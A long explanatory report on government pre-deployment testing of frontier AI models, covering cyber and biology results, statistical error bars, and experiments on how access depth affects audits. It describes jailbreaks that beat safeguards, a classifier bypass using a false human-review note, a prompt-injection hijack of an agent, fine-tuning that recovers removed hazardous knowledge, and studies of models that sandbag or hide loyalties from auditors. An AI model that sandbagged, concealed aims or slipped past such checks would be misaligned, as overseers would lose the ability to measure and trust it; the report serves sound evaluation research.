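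The two institutes' cyber results disagreed for both models. Sonnet did slightly worse than the best reference model on the American tasks and better on the British ones, while o1 did better on the American tasks and worse on the British ones. Most of the gaps were small, which makes the disagreement less alarming. For example, Sonnet solved 36% of the 14 apprentice-level tasks in its test and the older version of Sonnet solved 29%, which is five tasks against four. The apparent improvement in hacking ability therefore rests on a single task.

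UK AISI withheld its biology results, so only US AISI's are public. US AISI used five question sets from LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark on practical laboratory research. Sonnet did much worse than human experts at planning molecular cloning, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, and about as well as them at reading tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it did significantly worse than the experts without tools, but slightly better than them once US AISI gave it programming tools for handling sequences. A tester who used only the question set would have missed this result, which was the most important one.

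The same tools brought o1 close to expert level on sequences. On cloning, o1 reached expert level when US AISI took its most frequent answer over 20 trials. US AISI also made some of the sequence questions open-ended to see whether models were getting marks by eliminating wrong options, and scores generally fell. Some of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 for a DNA fragment whose correct length was 379.

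For its software tests, US AISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which an agent tries to make a machine-learning model better or faster. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting point, and 100% means matching the best human result. US AISI found no statistically significant difference between Sonnet and its predecessor. UK AISI's tests ranged from repairing a broken server to finding information on the web.

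The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet. US AISI found that variants of publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, got answers to most of the harmful requests in every category it tested. UK AISI reused, unchanged, an attack it had tuned on the older Sonnet. Under this attack, the new model complied with 77.8% of a selection of HarmBench requests on a single try and 97.8% within five tries. The attack did not make the model noticeably less capable. On difficult science questions, Sonnet scored 60.6% without it and 60.1% with it.

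The safeguard result is the best-supported finding in either report. It does not depend on a gap of one or two tasks, the two institutes reached it separately, and staff checked samples of the automatic grading by hand. The institutes published no equivalent result for o1. The version they had lacked some of the protections planned for release, so testing its safeguards would have taught them little about the released product.

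### How much a ten-point gap is worth

The most striking cyber result was o1's 45% on Cybench against 35% for the best reference models. It solved 18 of the 40 tasks, and the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview (an earlier release of o1) solved 14 each. The 40 tasks stand in for all the similar tasks that the institute could have chosen, and another 40 would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary for this reason. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, it is

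SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives √(0.45 × 0.55 / 40) = 0.079 for o1 and √(0.35 × 0.65 / 40) = 0.075 for the reference model, or about 8 percentage points each. If the two scores came from independent samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(0.079² + 0.075²) = 0.109

The gap of 0.10 is therefore about 0.9 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they treat a difference as more than chance. At the same success rates, that would take 190 tasks, nearly five times as many as Cybench has. This figure comes from solving 0.10 = 2 × √((0.2475 + 0.2275) / n) for n, the number of tasks, where 0.2475 and 0.2275 are the values of p(1 − p) for the two models.

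The samples were not independent, though, because both models attempted the same 40 tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models task by task in such cases. Some tasks are hard for every model and some are easy for every model, and in a paired comparison this shared variation cancels out. The standard error becomes

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results. Here r is about 0.8, because o1 solved all 14 of the tasks that the upgraded Sonnet solved, plus four more. The standard error of the difference falls to just under 5 points, and the same ten-point gap is now about 2.1 standard errors.

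o1's apparent lead rests entirely on four tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran simulations in which they knew each model's true ability, and found that the usual formulas, including those for paired comparisons, give error bars that are too small when a test has few tasks. An exact calculation avoids this problem. If the two models were equally good, each of the four tasks on which they differed would be equally likely to favour either model. The chance that all four would favour the same one is then 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight, which most researchers would not call significant.

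The results for single tasks are more informative than either calculation. o1 solved three tasks that no reference model solved, all of them in cryptography. It solved one of these in only one attempt out of ten. A model with a one-in-ten chance per attempt would fail all ten about 35% of the time, so o1 could easily have scored 42.5% instead of 45%. But it solved another, "Permuted", in all ten attempts, while the four reference models failed all 40 of their attempts, and luck is not a plausible explanation for that difference. o1 had almost certainly gained some ability in cryptography, but the evidence that it was better at hacking in general was weak. The institutes' own summary similarly described o1 as largely on a par with the reference models except in cryptography.

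Even 190 tasks might not be enough for an unpaired comparison, because tasks from the same competition tend to resemble one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that 40 coding tasks drawn from two software projects were only about as informative as 26 drawn at random from the whole benchmark. Cybench draws on four competitions, so adding more tasks from the same four would help less than the formula suggests.

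We can do these calculations for Cybench only because US AISI published every model's success rate on every task. UK AISI did not do this for its cyber tasks, with good reason, since most of them were private. Outsiders therefore can't make the paired comparison there, and UK AISI's figures are harder to check. At the apprentice level, those figures also rest on even fewer tasks.

### What the error bars leave out

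A standard error of this kind covers only the choice of tasks. The institutes cautioned that it did not cover the design of the agent, and their two reports, published a month apart, suggest how much that design can matter. Both exercises tested the same older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 46% on US AISI's machine-learning tasks in November and 30% in December. The December results list only eight of the nine tasks, but its score on those eight still fell from 44% to 30%. Between the two exercises, US AISI had doubled the number of attempts, raised the message limit and limited each attempt to two hours of running tools. On UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, the upgraded Sonnet's score rose from 36% to 46%.

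Some of this is probably chance. Still, the older Sonnet's score changed by more than the ten-point lead that made o1's cyber result stand out, even though the model was the same. Comparing o1's December score with Sonnet's November score of 57% would have made o1 look clearly worse at this work, but the two models were level in December. The institutes were right to rerun the reference models each time, although this used up part of a short access period.

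The reports also show signs of haste. The o1 report's summary gives the model's apprentice-level score as 46%, but the report's detailed results and NIST's overview give 36%. The Sonnet report's summary gives the best reference model's machine learning score as 48%, but the report's results section gives 46%. UK AISI disclosed that it had not attempted some software tasks the intended number of times, and that it might have recorded some technical failures as failures by the model. None of these errors changes a conclusion, and UK AISI's disclosures make it easier to trust than an institute that reports no mistakes.

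Both governments have since worked on the statistics. NIST has acknowledged that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, sets out models that estimate how difficult each task is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are already precise.

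### What the reports reveal about the testers

The American tests used public benchmarks throughout. Any competent university group could have run Cybench or LAB-Bench on Sonnet the day after its release, so running them is weak evidence of a capacity unique to governments. US AISI did improve the benchmarks by fixing faulty challenges, adding the sequence tools and rewriting questions. But developers can train on public tasks, deliberately or by accident, and a model that has seen the answers will look more capable than it is. NIST later addressed this problem with a programme, begun in July 2026, that uses test data developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

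UK AISI's 32 private cyber tasks are better evidence of what a government can test, because writing them required offensive hacking skills. The institute also used them to look for signs that models had memorised the public tasks. Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks, which could mean it had seen some of the public ones in training, but there were too few tasks to be sure.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the overview on NIST's website, calls the institute's software tests "privately developed", but the technical report credits every group of tasks to an outside source. More than half came from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and the others came from a public benchmark for AI assistants, a website of server-repair puzzles and OpenAI itself. Borrowing good tests is fine, but someone who read only the overview would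 overestimate how many tests the institute had built itself by then.

US AISI also drew on specialists from elsewhere in government for the o1 exercise. Cyber experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) joined its staff in reading transcripts of the models' attempts, and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the models might be able to do in real operations. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security supplied experts for the biology tests. Few organisations outside government could assemble such a group, so this is among the strongest evidence of state capacity in either report. However, the report does not set out the experts' opinions separately, so their contribution is hard to judge. In Britain, the Home Office helped UK AISI write some of the criminal requests for its safeguard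 tests.

UK AISI's specialists also worked with Sonnet directly. On three cyber tasks, they gave the model hints or corrected its steps to find out how much human help it needed. In one task, Sonnet consistently found two of the three weaknesses in a system but could not exploit the cryptographic one, even with extra hints. This result is more useful than a score of zero because a real attacker might be able to supply the missing step. The o1 report has no equivalent section. UK AISI wrote there that it could not assess the ceiling of o1's capabilities because of time constraints and the limits of the exercise, and that more time for elicitation and manual probing would have yielded more insight.

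Money was another limit. In both exercises, the institutes spent much less on running a model than it would have cost to pay a person to do the same tasks, and they acknowledged that their results might therefore understate what the models could do. How much this mattered depended on the model. With Sonnet, lowering the limit from 100 messages to 50 reduced the Cybench success rate by less than one percentage point, so a higher limit would probably have changed little. But o1 was still solving new tasks at message counts where the other models had levelled off, so the limit may well have stopped it before it had solved all the tasks it could.

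o1's faults make its low scores harder to interpret as well. On "Bugged Tools", a test in which an agent has to work with software that may be faulty, it succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for o1-preview. UK AISI gave each model ten attempts at each of 1,000 versions of the test, so chance is not the explanation. o1 may have been worse at the task, or the early version's trouble with calling tools may have spoiled its attempts. The institutes made no claims about other versions of o1 and noted that one better suited to tools might score higher. A government that receives an unfinished model can spend much of its access period finding out about faults that the developer is about to fix.

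Most of UK AISI's cyber tasks were at the two lowest skill levels. Only two required an expert, and none required the skills of state hackers. These tasks were adequate in 2024, when every model in the Sonnet exercise failed all three tasks at practitioner level or above. The institute could detect a model that was becoming useful to a beginner, but it would have needed new tasks to measure how far a much stronger model exceeded an expert.

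Both technical reports begin with a disclaimer that nobody should read the results as an indication of whether a model is safe or appropriate to release. The disclaimer is partly official caution, but it is also correct, because the institutes mostly tested whether a new model was more capable than models already on sale. A finding that it was about the same is reassuring only if the older models were harmless, and the institutes did not try to establish that in either exercise. The biology tests covered general laboratory skills but not knowledge of biological weapons. A minister therefore could not have learned from the published results whether o1 could help an amateur make a pathogen, though the unpublished results may have covered this.

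The developers received the findings in time to act on them. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and the o1 overview both confirm this, but neither mentions any change a company made as a result. OpenAI noted in its own safety report on o1 that the two institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model", but it left out their results.

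## Experiments on how depth of access changes what testers find

In the joint evaluations of 2024, the American and British institutes tested Sonnet and o1 by giving them tasks and reading their outputs. Nobody can rerun those tests to see whether access to the models' internals would have changed the conclusions. But researchers have since planted hidden abilities or aims in open models to check which methods find them. Fine-tuning has made a large difference to what testers discover, while reading a model's internals has made a smaller and less reliable one.

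### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers need more than the ability to query a model. They pointed out that a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can receive 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different 20-token prompts. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these, so they have to guess which ones matter. By guessing, testers find common failures but often miss jailbreaks and backdoors, which depend on unusual inputs.

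Testers who can only send queries can't examine the model separately from its filters, so they may not know whether the model or a filter stopped a harmful answer. Their choice of prompts affects the result, and a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it without correcting the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't solve these problems, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answers.

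Access to a model's internals gives testers more methods. With gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, they can search for harmful prompts systematically instead of by trial and error. If they can't find a prompt that causes a failure, they can try to provoke the failure by altering the model's activations directly or by fine-tuning the model.

Casper and colleagues also argued that access to a model's internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent, which is very hard to get from queries. If a tester worries that a model panders to its users' politics, finding that nothing in its activations distinguishes a conservative user from a liberal one would be more reassuring than finding no pandering in sample conversations. They argued that access to documents and data helps testers too. A tester who knows what the developer has already tested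 can test something else, and one who has the developer's code doesn't have to spend weeks finding settings for fine-tuning.

This was a review of other people's research, not an experiment, and part of its evidence applies less well to language models. Gradient-based attacks work best on image classifiers because pixel values, unlike words, vary continuously. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that some of the most effective attacks on language models were prompts that people wrote or helped to write. As evidence for white-box methods, they cited researchers who had broken GPT-4 and Claude 2 with attacks developed on open models, but this also means that testers can get some of the benefit without the closed model's weights.

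*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access. It treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists several advantages: the results match how the system would behave in practice, the same tests work on any model, and the risks are lower than with deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since neither claims that queries are useless or always enough, but they leave open when a government should insist on deeper access.

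Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels. Level 1, for minor updates and low-risk models, gives testers at least 20 working days to query the model, including versions without safeguards, and read its raw reasoning. Level 2, for significant jumps in ability, adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the responses of the safety filters. Level 3, which might suit a model whose release depends on the results, adds full access to activations and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data and more time. Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which does not specify what each standard requires.

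In the scheme, Charnock and colleagues assume that each step up in access improves what testers find, based on existing research and discussions with experts.

### Changing the weights to estimate the worst case

The strongest evidence for that assumption concerns fine-tuning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods that aim to remove hazardous biology knowledge to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They saved the model at eight stages of each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, five that used only prompts and six that changed the model's weights or activations.

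They measured recovery with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that people could misuse. Guessing would score about 25%. The table shows the best version from each removal method.

| Removal method | Score before attack | After best prompt attack | After best change to weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
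| Grad Diff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |

The best prompt attack recovered between 1 and 14 points. Changes to the model recovered at least 31 points for every method except TAR, and the TAR model was of little use because it struggled to write fluent text. A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that most of these models had lost the knowledge, but one who could fine-tune them would have found most of it still there, using at most 128 examples and 16 training steps per attack.

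Most of the gains in the other rows probably came from knowledge the models already had, even though the strongest attacks fine-tuned them on biology papers. If fine-tuning had taught the models much new biology, it would probably have raised the original model's score too. Changes to that model's weights or activations raised its score by only one point, although a prompt attack showed that it could reach 75%.

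Che and colleagues also examined what testers can learn by fine-tuning a closed model, whose users can only send it prompts. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI then ran a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Testers could therefore use fine-tuning to cautiously estimate what a future jailbreak might extract.

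It is an estimate rather than an upper limit, because UK AISI's prompts did better on five models and prompts also did better on the original model. All 65 models came from the same small model, and many were successive stages of one training run, so they provide less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would. The estimate may also overstate the danger. If users cannot alter a closed model's weights, the knowledge that fine-tuning recovers is a risk only if someone steals the model or finds a prompt that extracts the knowledge. Anyone can fine-tune an open model as the testers did. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks and defences of this kind in a common toolkit, which could save a government team from building its own.

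### Looking for models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is when a model conceals its true abilities in a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether skilled people could detect it. The experiment is especially relevant to governments because the testers in the final game were UK AISI staff. An opposing team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on at least one test. The other three did not, but two of those behaved oddly in ways meant to mislead the testers. The testers had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

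In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes, simple detectors that read a model's activations, to look for signs of deception, but they could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, accused all three honest models of sandbagging and wrote that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. They gave a 95% chance of sandbagging to an honest model that was a copy of the small public model they had been using as a trusted comparison, padded to look larger.

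For the second phase, the testers got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. They now classified two of the five correctly. Three verdicts had changed, two for the better and one for the worse. Cedar's score rose sharply after it was trained on one worked example of a test, and the testers correctly concluded that it had been holding back. But they wrongly dropped their suspicion of Oak, which underperformed only on a set of hacking tasks. They ran out of time to train Oak on those tasks, so they trained it on others and saw no improvement in its hacking. Later analysis found that training on one worked hacking example would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points.

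The game did not cleanly compare API access with access to weights, because the testers could already read activations in the first phase, the second phase gave them more time as well as more access, and there was only one team. It is more informative about why access did or didn't help. The probes correctly signalled deception in Cedar during the first phase, and relying on them would have led to somewhat better verdicts. But oddities such as double negatives also triggered them in other models, and the testers had no good way to check which signals were real, so they did not trust the probes enough to act on them.

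Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. Training on one correct example from the test in question restored full performance in every case. But fine-tuning sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, in one case by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A government needs to know whether a model was sandbagging if it is deciding whether to trust the model, but it may not need to if it only wants to measure what the model can do, since it can use the higher score either way.

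Taylor and colleagues cautioned that models trained to underperform on cue may be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform for reasons of their own. The method also needs examples of correct work, which may not exist for open-ended tasks such as research. Simpler methods can still catch poorly hidden sandbagging. In a trial game with easier models, testers who had only transcripts, prompts and 40 person-hours identified one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged none of the others.

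### Looking for hidden aims

A model can also conceal an aim. In a 2025 game led by researchers at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams with different means of investigation to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With so few teams, the one failure could reflect a difference in access, skill or luck. Comparing the methods gives more direct evidence. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that analysing the 2025 model's activations could recover the objective, while asking the model about it never did under realistic conditions.

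Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, in which the three best tools were all black-box, a result that challenges the case for white-box access. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and then made ten guesses about what the behaviour was. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat interface and 58% with the best tool.

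White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to investigate, but reduced it by about four percentage points on versions with stronger training against confessing. One white-box tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

However, the best tools had the target model continue raw text, write the user's side of a conversation or complete an answer that the tester had begun. A second model supplied these tools with varied inputs. An ordinary chat interface doesn't offer these options, so a government would still have to ask for them. It would be a small request, because they expose much less of the model than its weights do.

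The agent also made poor use of its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it had a tool for making the model continue raw text, it never used it. The success rate rose when the researchers automated the tool's use. The low scores for white-box tools may therefore partly reflect the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model. A skilled person might get more from the same tools, but a government's staff might have the same trouble as the agent.

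Lamerton and Roger found a kind of hidden aim that queries almost never revealed. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, another open model, to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only in narrow circumstances. In new conversations that met those conditions, the models encouraged such acts about 70% of the time. Five black-box methods detected nothing when testers did not know whom the model favoured, even if they knew the triggering circumstances. Even when testers knew the politician's name, no method had a detection rate above 17%.

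Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate random samples of it, and the ratings picked out harmful examples even when these made up only about 3% of the data, although with more false alarms. This qualifies the view of Charnock and colleagues that a tester with the full dataset would still struggle to find a backdoor using queries alone. However, the harmful examples were easy to recognise because they openly encouraged violence. Subtler examples from a developer or intruder might be much harder to spot. The models were also small, and the experiment did not test white-box methods.

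### What an API can settle, and what it can't

When a model solves a task through an API, this shows that the model can do the task, unless it cheated or had memorised the answer. Access to the weights would add nothing to that finding. A failure proves much less, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, more attempts or a little fine-tuning. Che and colleagues describe the worst behaviour testers find by prompting as a lower bound on the worst that prompts could produce.

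Some arithmetic shows how weak the evidence from failures can be. If a behaviour appears in a share p of responses, the chance that n independent queries all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 responses, a tester who sends 10,000 queries has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). A product that answers 10 million requests a day would give that answer about 100 times daily. These estimates assume that testers' prompts resemble those of users. If the behaviour requires a trigger that no tester thinks of, the test won't elicit it, and sending more queries without the trigger won't help.

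For cyber ability, this means that deeper access matters most when a model fails, because a government needs more access to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can. When o1 solved a cryptography task in all ten attempts, the institutes could tell that it had the ability without access to its weights. Similarly, if a model breaks into every simulated network that a government can build, the government's staff can report a danger with only API access. But Oak's low hacking score looked like ordinary weakness, and only fine-tuning on the right task would have corrected it.

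In 2024, an attack using queries got past the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards, which proved that they could be broken. If it had failed, testers would have learned only that this particular attack didn't work. Deeper access lets testers examine the filters separately, and fine-tuning gives them some idea of what other attacks might achieve. Che and colleagues found that adding tampering results to prompt results improved predictions of the worst prompt attack only moderately, raising the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. For a model with public weights, testing safeguards with prompts alone misses an obvious threat, because users can retrain the model.

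Hidden aims are harder to test for because a model that admits to a secret loyalty might be making it up. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' activations to make them more honest, the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. It is easier to confirm a specific suspicion than to form one. When Lamerton and Roger supplied the politician's name and the circumstances that triggered the loyalty, their medium-sized model showed it in 18% of responses, compared with 4% to 8% when they substituted other politicians. A government would need some lead, perhaps from the training data or an informant, before it could run such a check.

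### The security case against deeper access

Weights are the main worry, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers may also be able to work out a model's size and design from its log-probabilities. Testers who probe safety filters build up a list of ways past them that would be valuable to an attacker. Someone with a helpful-only model could misuse it, and evaluators who work with several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Government testers may add to the risk, since foreign intelligence services have an obvious reason to target them.

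Supporters of deeper access reply that the weights can stay with the developer. Testers could work in secure rooms on company premises. Casper and colleagues cite a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Alternatively, testers could write their tests on a mock version of the model and data, then submit them for the developer to run on the real one. Temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements would reduce the remaining risk. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

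These replies are convincing about bulk theft of weights but less so about subtler leaks. Casper and colleagues accept that nobody has yet worked out how to build an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure. Some combinations of internal values could let an outsider reconstruct the weights. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments that hide each side's secrets from the other, still require all parties to be online at once. Both papers rely mainly on precedents from industries such as finance, and neither measures how often evaluators leak.

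Some of the proposed protections also expose the government's secrets. If the developer runs the queries, it sees them and could train the next model to pass. A government could not submit a test based on classified weapons knowledge this way, and bringing the test to the company's offices would not be much easier. A solution would have to protect both sides, which probably means using a facility that both trust.

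Graded access is the most practical response because it limits the risk to cases where the benefit justifies it. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already provide Level 2 access, which includes fine-tuning and log-probabilities, without significant security risks. The experiments mostly support stopping at Level 2 for now, because fine-tuning produced the largest gains and the best tools in *AuditBench* did not require activations. The main exception is training data, which Lamerton and Roger found more useful than any of their queries. Level 2 includes only an outline of it.

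Of the objections to deeper access, the claim that staff could not use it has the most experimental support. UK AISI's testers had probes that pointed to the right model, but the testers set the results aside. They did not use sparse autoencoders, which break activations into interpretable features, because training one for each model would have taken too long. A developer could help by supplying code, working settings and an engineer to answer questions, and practice games would teach staff which signals to trust. Fine-tuning on a single example requires much less expertise, which is another reason to ask for it first.

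### What the experiments can't show about a government under time pressure

Testers in the UK AISI game had 240 person-hours, or six weeks of work for one person. They had prepared most of their methods in advance and were looking for only one kind of problem, although in five models. In a real pre-deployment evaluation, they would probably have one model but many more questions, about biology, hacking, safeguards and hidden aims. They might not get to some useful tests, just as testers in the game didn't get to the hacking test that would have caught Oak, although it was available.

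Deeper access can make a shortage of time worse. Charnock and colleagues expect testers to need longer to use more kinds of access, and think detailed information about a model is less useful when testing time is short. With only a few days, a government might learn more from a helpful-only model and tests it already knows how to run than from full access to the weights. This last comparison is a guess, because none of the experiments varied time and access separately.

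The testers in the sandbagging game also knew that some of the models might be deceiving them, and the rules rewarded confident accusations. Officials who test a commercial product have less reason to expect deception. They would probably accuse fewer honest models and miss more dishonest ones, but the game can't be used to estimate by how much. The models in the game also stayed the same during testing, whereas a developer may still be changing a model while the government tests it.

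Most of these experiments also used smaller, open models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, which a modest team can retrain in a reasonable time. Fine-tuning a leading commercial model requires far more computing or the developer's help. Taylor and colleagues also warned that training a reasoning model on another model's worked examples could disrupt its reasoning, so the method that worked best in their game might damage the models a government most wants to test.

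## What access testers have actually received

Experiments can show which kinds of access are worth asking for, but a government gets only the access developers agree to give it. Outsiders have to piece together a record of that access from press reports, company posts, the reports developers publish with new models, and the institutes' own accounts.

### The disputes of 2024 and 2025

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models before their release. The chair's written statement did not oblige any company to hand over a model. This allowed governments and companies to leave with different understandings of the agreement, and within months it appeared that they had.

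*AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models* summarizes a Financial Times report that by February 2024, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the British institute to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. The institute had begun testing models already on sale and also had access to Google's unreleased Gemini Ultra. The companies' concern about timing was reasonable, since it is hard to plan a launch around a test of unknown length. But the stakes for them were low, because no policy prevented a company from releasing a model that the institute had found risky.

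In April, Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having given the institute access for pre-release tests. Anthropic had already released Claude 3 without giving the institute time to test it first, and Google DeepMind seemed to be the only developer that had given it access. Remarks by two company leaders did not contradict the report. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to jumping through hoops in every jurisdiction and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

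The institute's own statements were more positive, but they are consistent with Politico's account. In May 2024, AISI wrote that it had tested "a frontier model" before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. One model is what we would expect if only Google DeepMind had provided access. But a commentator on AI policy wrote that people at the institute and at one of the companies had said privately that the Politico story was very wrong, and that they couldn't say more because the models were still secret. This is hearsay, and outsiders can't check it because the public record would look the same whether access was secret or never given.

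Whoever was right in April, Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, and by October AISI referred to "several pre-deployment tests". *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that an OpenAI model was among the 16. Officials said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because AISI was "world leading", and hoped that promised legislation would make it easier to work with more companies. "Several" out of 16 suggests that most of the first year's tests were on models already available to the public.

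The second dispute was about timing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without key safety information. At the end of August, in a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British lawmakers, including former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies had signed these commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that signatories had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside organisations such as government institutes had taken part in the testing.

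Google DeepMind at first did not answer a press question about government testing, but later told Time magazine that it had shared the model with UK AISI. Time also established that the institute had not received the model before release.

The lawmakers had a stronger case on disclosure than on access. The Seoul commitments, as Fortune described them, required companies to say whether governments had been involved, and Google took months to do so. The commitments did not clearly require Google to give a government the model before launch. Still, readers told only that Google "shared" the model with the institute would probably have assumed it did so early enough to affect the release. Isaac and Larter's later statement that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute on its most capable models since 2023 could mislead readers in the same way, because a company can supply one model before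 launch and the next one afterwards. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it did name UK AISI among the bodies given early access.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave in 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. These are the most detailed public descriptions of the access any developer has given a government.

OpenAI asked UK AISI to attack the safeguards meant to stop its products from helping with biological weapons. The institute's team of specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI systems looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on many forbidden requests with little adjustment. OpenAI gave the team prototypes of unreleased safeguards, "helpful-only" models and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. The team could also read the reasoning of the monitoring models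 that judge whether a conversation is dangerous, and OpenAI switched off some protections during testing so the team could examine the others separately.

Being able to read a monitor's reasoning largely solves the problem, raised by Casper and colleagues, of telling a model's refusal from a filter's block. Testers can see, for example, that the monitor let a request through because it mistook a question about growing a bacterium for one about brewing. They can then write a better attack without hundreds of blind attempts. OpenAI reported that the institute sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and that some of them led it to change its software, retrain its filters or alter how it enforced its policies.

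CAISI worked on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. Its staff found two new flaws that at first seemed harmless because of OpenAI's protections. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through instructions hidden in what it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

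Anthropic gave both institutes several configurations of its models, from unprotected to fully protected, over repeated rounds of testing. It also gave them prototypes of its classifiers, the classifiers' live scores for each message, and documents on known weaknesses. The testers found they could get past an early classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content, a flaw Anthropic then patched. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic responded by redesigning the safeguards instead of blocking that one attack.

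The two accounts are the best available evidence that findings from tests under an access agreement get used, because the testers found specific flaws and the developers made changes as a result. They also suggest that repeated access is more useful than a single test before launch. A team that returns to the same system can check whether a repair worked, and it doesn't have to spend its first week learning how the filters work together.

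However, nearly all of this work was on safeguards and product security. A company benefits when skilled outsiders find its jailbreaks before criminals do. It has less to gain from letting a government look for hidden aims in a model or study how the company trained it. OpenAI's list includes the workings of its safety filters, which Charnock and colleagues place in the second of their proposed access levels. It does not include weights, training data, or the ability to fine-tune, which made the largest difference in the experiments.

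### Claude Mythos Preview

In work published in April 2026, UK AISI tested the capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The institute had built "The Last Ones", a simulation of a 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI reported that it finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, so the institute had evidently been given a large token allowance.

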